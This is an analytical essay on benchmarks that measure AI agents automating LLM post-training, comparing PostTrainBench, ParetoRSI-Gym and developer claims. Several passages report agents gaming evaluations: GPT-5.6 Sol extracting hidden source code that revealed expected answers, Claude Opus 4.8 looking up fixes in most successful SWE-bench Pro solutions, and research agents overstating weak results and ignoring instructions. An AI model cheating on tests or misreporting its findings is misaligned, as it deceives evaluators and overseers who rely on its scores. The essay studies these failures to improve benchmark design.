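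### Is it cheating to copy a better model?

PostTrainBench allows distillation from an open model that runs on the agent's own GPU, but *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* cautions that this may let an agent raise its score with a fairly simple strategy.

In the RSI-Dojo tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distilled from a larger teacher model in ten projects, while GLM-5.2 did so in only two. Six of DeepSeek's ten were for creative writing or health advice. An agent that matched the official models on those two targets would score about 12.5 points more in total than if it left the model untrained. DeepSeek finished 6.8 points ahead of GLM-5.2, so distillation could account for the whole lead, but only a run without a teacher could show whether it did.

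There is a good case for allowing agents to distill from a local teacher model. Google used distillation to train Gemma 3, and Rank and colleagues expect that agents will probably need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods to catch up with the official models. Banning distillation would exclude a normal part of the work. Running a local teacher also uses part of the agent's ten hours, whereas a call to OpenAI uses computing power from outside the budget.

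But the score then depends partly on which teachers are available. If a stronger open model comes out, the same agent could score higher. A teacher may also have been trained on the test questions and pass some of them on, which would be hard to detect by reading the agent's code.

The original rules were unclear about whether an agent could distill from the official instruct version of the model it was training. The agent's instructions forbade it to download that version, but the judge's instructions allowed agents to download and run any model. An agent that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on answers from the official Qwen3-1.7B would have broken its own instructions but could still have passed the judge. A simple solution would be to report scores with and without a teacher model separately.

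### When the result depends on how cheating counts

Cheating can distort other measurements far more than it distorts PostTrainBench's total. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

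| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of them. The totals varied less on PostTrainBench, where the same three treatments of Opus 4.6's HumanEval runs gave 23.2, 25.7 and at most 29.4, because HumanEval is only one of seven targets and a model can't score above 100%.

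Counting cheating as failure is the safest rule for a leaderboard, but it can produce a score far below what a model could achieve without cheating. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, audited runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the agent had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Counting those solutions as failures would have lowered its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, the agent still scored 73.0%. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, unless it remembered some of the fixes from training.

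PostTrainBench can't restrict the internet in the same way, because finding data is part of the task. But its team could block the known copies of the test questions and rerun the flagged projects, as it did for the agents that had edited the chat template.

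## What would a benchmark have to measure to stand for frontier training work?

Even a score earned without cheating on a fine-tuning benchmark only measures how well an agent does a small job. On FT-Bench, FT-Dojo and PostTrainBench, agents train models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on one GPU for about half a day, and each trained model has to do well on a single target. Teams at frontier laboratories work for months on much larger general-purpose models, which they train on many GPUs at once. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that ten hours on one GPU doesn't reflect the timelines or distributed training of real post-training.

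A benchmark could cover much of this distance without a laboratory's budget if it tested the decisions that the small job leaves out.

### Open data and hidden tests

The agent should have to find or make its own training data, because deciding what a model should learn from is a large part of the work. Designers could measure this skill by running each agent twice, once with the open web and once with a good ready-made dataset. An agent that scores 30 with its own data and 40 with the supplied data loses ten points through its data work.

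The agent should also see only part of the target. A laboratory wants a model that can program, and no fixed list of questions defines that ability. One test could give the agent feedback during the project, and a different test of the same ability could supply the final score. The share of the gain that carries over is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain on the hidden test}}{\text{gain on the visible test}}$$

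Transfer is the gain on the hidden test divided by the gain on the visible one, so a model that gains ten points on the visible test and four on the hidden one has a transfer of 0.4. Transfer was negative on Yuan and colleagues' retrieval task, where the agents' scores on the hidden test fell below the baseline.

### Several abilities, with nothing lost

A general-purpose model has to improve at several things at once, so the agent should submit a single model to be scored on every test. The average score can rise even when the model gets worse at some of them. A stricter standard would require a Pareto improvement, meaning that the new model scores at least as well as the old one on every test and better on at least one.

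Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that nobody was trying to change, including safe behaviour. Designers could test the model before and after training on tasks unrelated to the target, including whether it still refuses to help with a weapon and still answers harmless questions that only sound dangerous. The largest drop would be more informative than the average. A base model has not yet learned to refuse anything, so for refusals the fine-tuned model would have to be compared with the official instruct model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* shows that suitable tests exist, since safety makes up 14.6% of the project's 281 practice tasks. None of PostTrainBench's seven targets is a safety test.

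### Scale, people and money

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25 H100s before training began. An agent would have to divide the model and the data among many GPUs, keep them all busy and recover when one fails. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes an example of this work, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

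A benchmark could include a modest version of frontier training work by having the agent move a project from one GPU to 16, train a larger model, and handle a deliberate hardware fault. It could also check whether a recipe chosen on a small model still helps a larger one. RSIBench-Data uses a larger model, but its agents don't have to manage the GPUs.

Human experts should do the same projects as the agents, with the same starting model, hardware and hours. RE-Bench made such a comparison and found that the winner depended on the time allowed, so a benchmark would need to test both experts and agents under several time limits.

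A benchmark would also have to measure the cost of each gain. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points for at most about $1,600, or $100 a point. GPT-5.2 gained 13.9 points for at most $875, or $63 a point. Opus's extra 1.8 points cost roughly $600 to $700 in model calls, which a ranking by score alone doesn't show.

Finally, the agent has to follow the rules. Designers should report how often it breaks them separately from its score, because if violations lower the score, a low score could result from either cheating or lack of skill.

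### How the existing benchmarks compare

None of the end-to-end benchmarks meets all these requirements. The main attempt to cover several abilities is ParetoRSI-Gym, which Wang, Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026.

| Requirement | FT-Bench | FT-Dojo | PostTrainBench | ParetoRSI-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data construction | Yes | Fixed pool, which other models may extend | Yes | Public datasets on Hugging Face, which the agent may rewrite |
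| Partly hidden target | Unclear | New questions from the same test | No | New questions, mostly from the same test |
| Several abilities in one model | No | No | No | Five subjects |
| Other abilities and safety kept | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Only losses among the five subjects |
| Larger models and several GPUs | 1.7 billion parameters; four GPUs in published plans | 7 billion; one GPU | 1.7 to 4 billion; one GPU | 3 to 7 billion; a fixed program runs the training |
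| Human experts on the same budget | No, they used other base models | Yes, but with only two training runs per task | No | A person selects from data that the agent found |
| Cost | Limit on rounds, not money | Cost of model calls reported | Cost of model calls and GPUs reported | About $3 of model calls per round |
| Compliance with rules | Mostly left to the agent | Test questions removed from the pool | AI judge reads the code | Automatic check for copied test text |

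### Five subjects in five rounds

In ParetoRSI-Gym, an agent has five rounds to improve a base model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming. In each round, it finds and downloads datasets from Hugging Face and selects up to 40,000 examples, with at most 15 million tokens in total. It also picks settings such as the learning rate. A fixed program then trains the model for one pass over the examples, using SFT with LoRA. The agent can continue from any earlier checkpoint or go back to the base model, so it can undo a bad round.

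The agent has about 30 minutes and $3 of model calls per round. It has to handle more subjects than an agent on PostTrainBench in a quarter of the time.

After each round, the agent receives scores on five practice tests of 150 to 200 questions, along with the model's answers. It records what it has learned in a notes file, and a program checks any score it cites as evidence. In one run, Claude noticed after the first round that the model still reasoned at length on finance questions, but not in the other four subjects. Claude attributed this to a dataset of economics questions with long worked answers, and kept adding more of those questions. The model's finance score rose from 18.8% to 26.0% over three rounds.

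The published results come from other questions, which the agent never sees. Wang and colleagues report the held-out accuracy of the last model and of the model with the best practice average,

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_{t,i}$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the practice score in subject $i$ after round $t$. For programming, the practice and final tests are different benchmarks. For the other four subjects, they are separate parts of the same benchmark, so the questions are new but the format is familiar.

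The agent's instructions state that teaching the model an answer format will gain nothing in the final result, but this turned out to be wrong, which weakens the hidden test. The largest relative gain was in medicine, where Ministral-3-3B's score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to format, because the base model often failed to end its answer with an option letter.

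### Small gains, mostly on one model

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, with an average gain of 2.3 points across three base models and five subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gained 0.6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in CheetahClaw, an open-source scaffold, lost 0.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also give the gains relative to the starting scores, as 9.2%, 3.1% and 2.9%. By this measure, the third agent improved its models even though their average score fell, because a seven-point rise from 24% is a 29% gain, while a seven-point fall from 70% is a 10% loss. The gains in points are easier to interpret.

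Nearly four-fifths of Claude's total gain in points came from medicine and programming on Ministral, and its average gain on Olmo-3-7B was about zero. The table shows the change in points for the best agent on each base model, and the results when a person reviewed the data an agent had found and decided what to train on.

| Base model | Who chose the data | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Programming | Average |
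|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 5 | −4.4 | +1.4 | +4.3 | 0.0 | +6.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Person | +7.2 | −6.1 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 | +1.4 | +14.8 | +2.0 | +12.6 | +5.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Person | +26.8 | −8.0 | +16.1 | +2.4 | +23.8 | +12.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.6 | +2.2 | −2.0 | +0.8 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Person | −3.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +6.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

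Every row contains at least one loss, so neither the agents nor the person achieved a Pareto improvement. The person did much better than the agents on Ministral and about as well on the other two models. Wang and colleagues don't say how long the person took, so this is weak evidence of how they would compare on equal budgets.

Reading the data may have been the person's advantage. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agents saw short previews but did not open any full training examples. One of Claude's runs on Olmo shows what can go wrong. Claude chose concise mathematical solutions because the limit on tokens favored short examples. But Olmo solved problems by reasoning at length, and after training on short solutions, its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, Claude switched to long solutions, and the score rose above its starting level with a seventh as many examples.

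Agents also had trouble keeping what they had gained. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, an earlier round had a better practice average than the last. In those seven, the final model scored worse than the earlier one in 24 of 35 subject-by-subject comparisons. In one run on Ministral, Claude's third round matched or beat the base model in every subject, but the next two rounds lost the gain in mathematics. That third round may have been lucky, since Claude lost an average of 4.3 points in mathematics over three repeats on the same base model.

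Wang and colleagues also estimate how many points are lost by handing in one model for all five subjects. The best round for a single subject beat the chosen round by 2.0 points on average. However, they identified the best rounds from the final test scores, which favours lucky rounds, as on FT-Bench. With five equally good models and a standard deviation of two points, luck alone would produce a gap of 2.3 points. The real loss could therefore be small.

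The scaffold mattered as well. On Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from a single run, but the best run beat Opus 5's average on that model.

### What the developers measure

Automated AI research looks more impressive in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measurements than in these benchmarks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

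The contrast with PostTrainBench is partly due to scoring, since a speedup has no fixed ceiling while accuracy can't exceed 100%. The task also gives quick feedback and involves no choice of data, much like the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't mean real training runs 52 times as fast. Comparing models' speedups is more informative because all the models start from the same code.

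In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a good reason to test recipes at more than one model size.

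In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). As Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure measures effort rather than results, so it doesn't mean that each person has gained three extra researchers. If five agents each spend a day on the same problem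 and the team uses one answer, that could still count as five agent-workdays.

OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This claim is about actual frontier post-training, so it is closer to the work in question than any benchmark, but outsiders can't easily check it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card doesn't mention the claim.

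### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the part of research that people still do in these examples. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, GPU credits, access to the open web and $3,000 for model calls to produce its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which has the highest of the official PostTrainBench scores given above.

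The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers overall marks of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents proposed sensible research directions but tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. They presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on paper length.

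The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and no researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days for comparison. The original authors spent months on them. But more time alone might not have helped the agents much. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

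These results are compatible with the companies' figures. OpenAI's definition leaves the direction of research to people, and Anthropic writes that Claude still has large gaps in judgement in choosing goals. Anthropic showed Claude Mythos Preview 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a poor direction, and another Claude model preferred its suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models beat that choice only about 20% of the time.

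### An early sign or a familiar recipe?

The case for small tasks depends partly on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, fine-tuning a small model involves much of the same work on a smaller scale. It is also practical to repeat a small test on every new agent, so researchers can see a trend well before any agent can run a whole project. Rank and colleagues offer PostTrainBench for this purpose.

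The main objection is that agents may only be following recipes from the web. Rank and colleagues accept this objection for the early gains, since simple SFT is common on the internet and therefore in the agents' pretraining data.

The datasets that agents chose in ParetoRSI-Gym fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of datasets they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.24 for runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. Runs of the same agent overlapped no more when they trained the same base model, so each agent seems to favour certain datasets regardless of the model it is training. But agents did well on Yuan and colleagues' task of teaching Talkie about later events, which is hardly a standard recipe.

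Kirgis and colleagues raise the deeper objection that, even on an unfamiliar task, an agent working to a metric fixed in advance never has to decide what evidence would answer a question or recognise that the whole approach has failed.

Designers could test the recipe objection by adding a baseline script that downloads the most popular dataset for each target and trains on it with default settings. Only a score above the script's would count as evidence of the agent's skill. They could also make the usual recipe fail, for example with an unfamiliar chat template or a popular dataset full of wrong answers, and see whether the agent notices. Small tasks would be a more convincing early indicator if the agents that passed these tests also did best with larger models on many GPUs.
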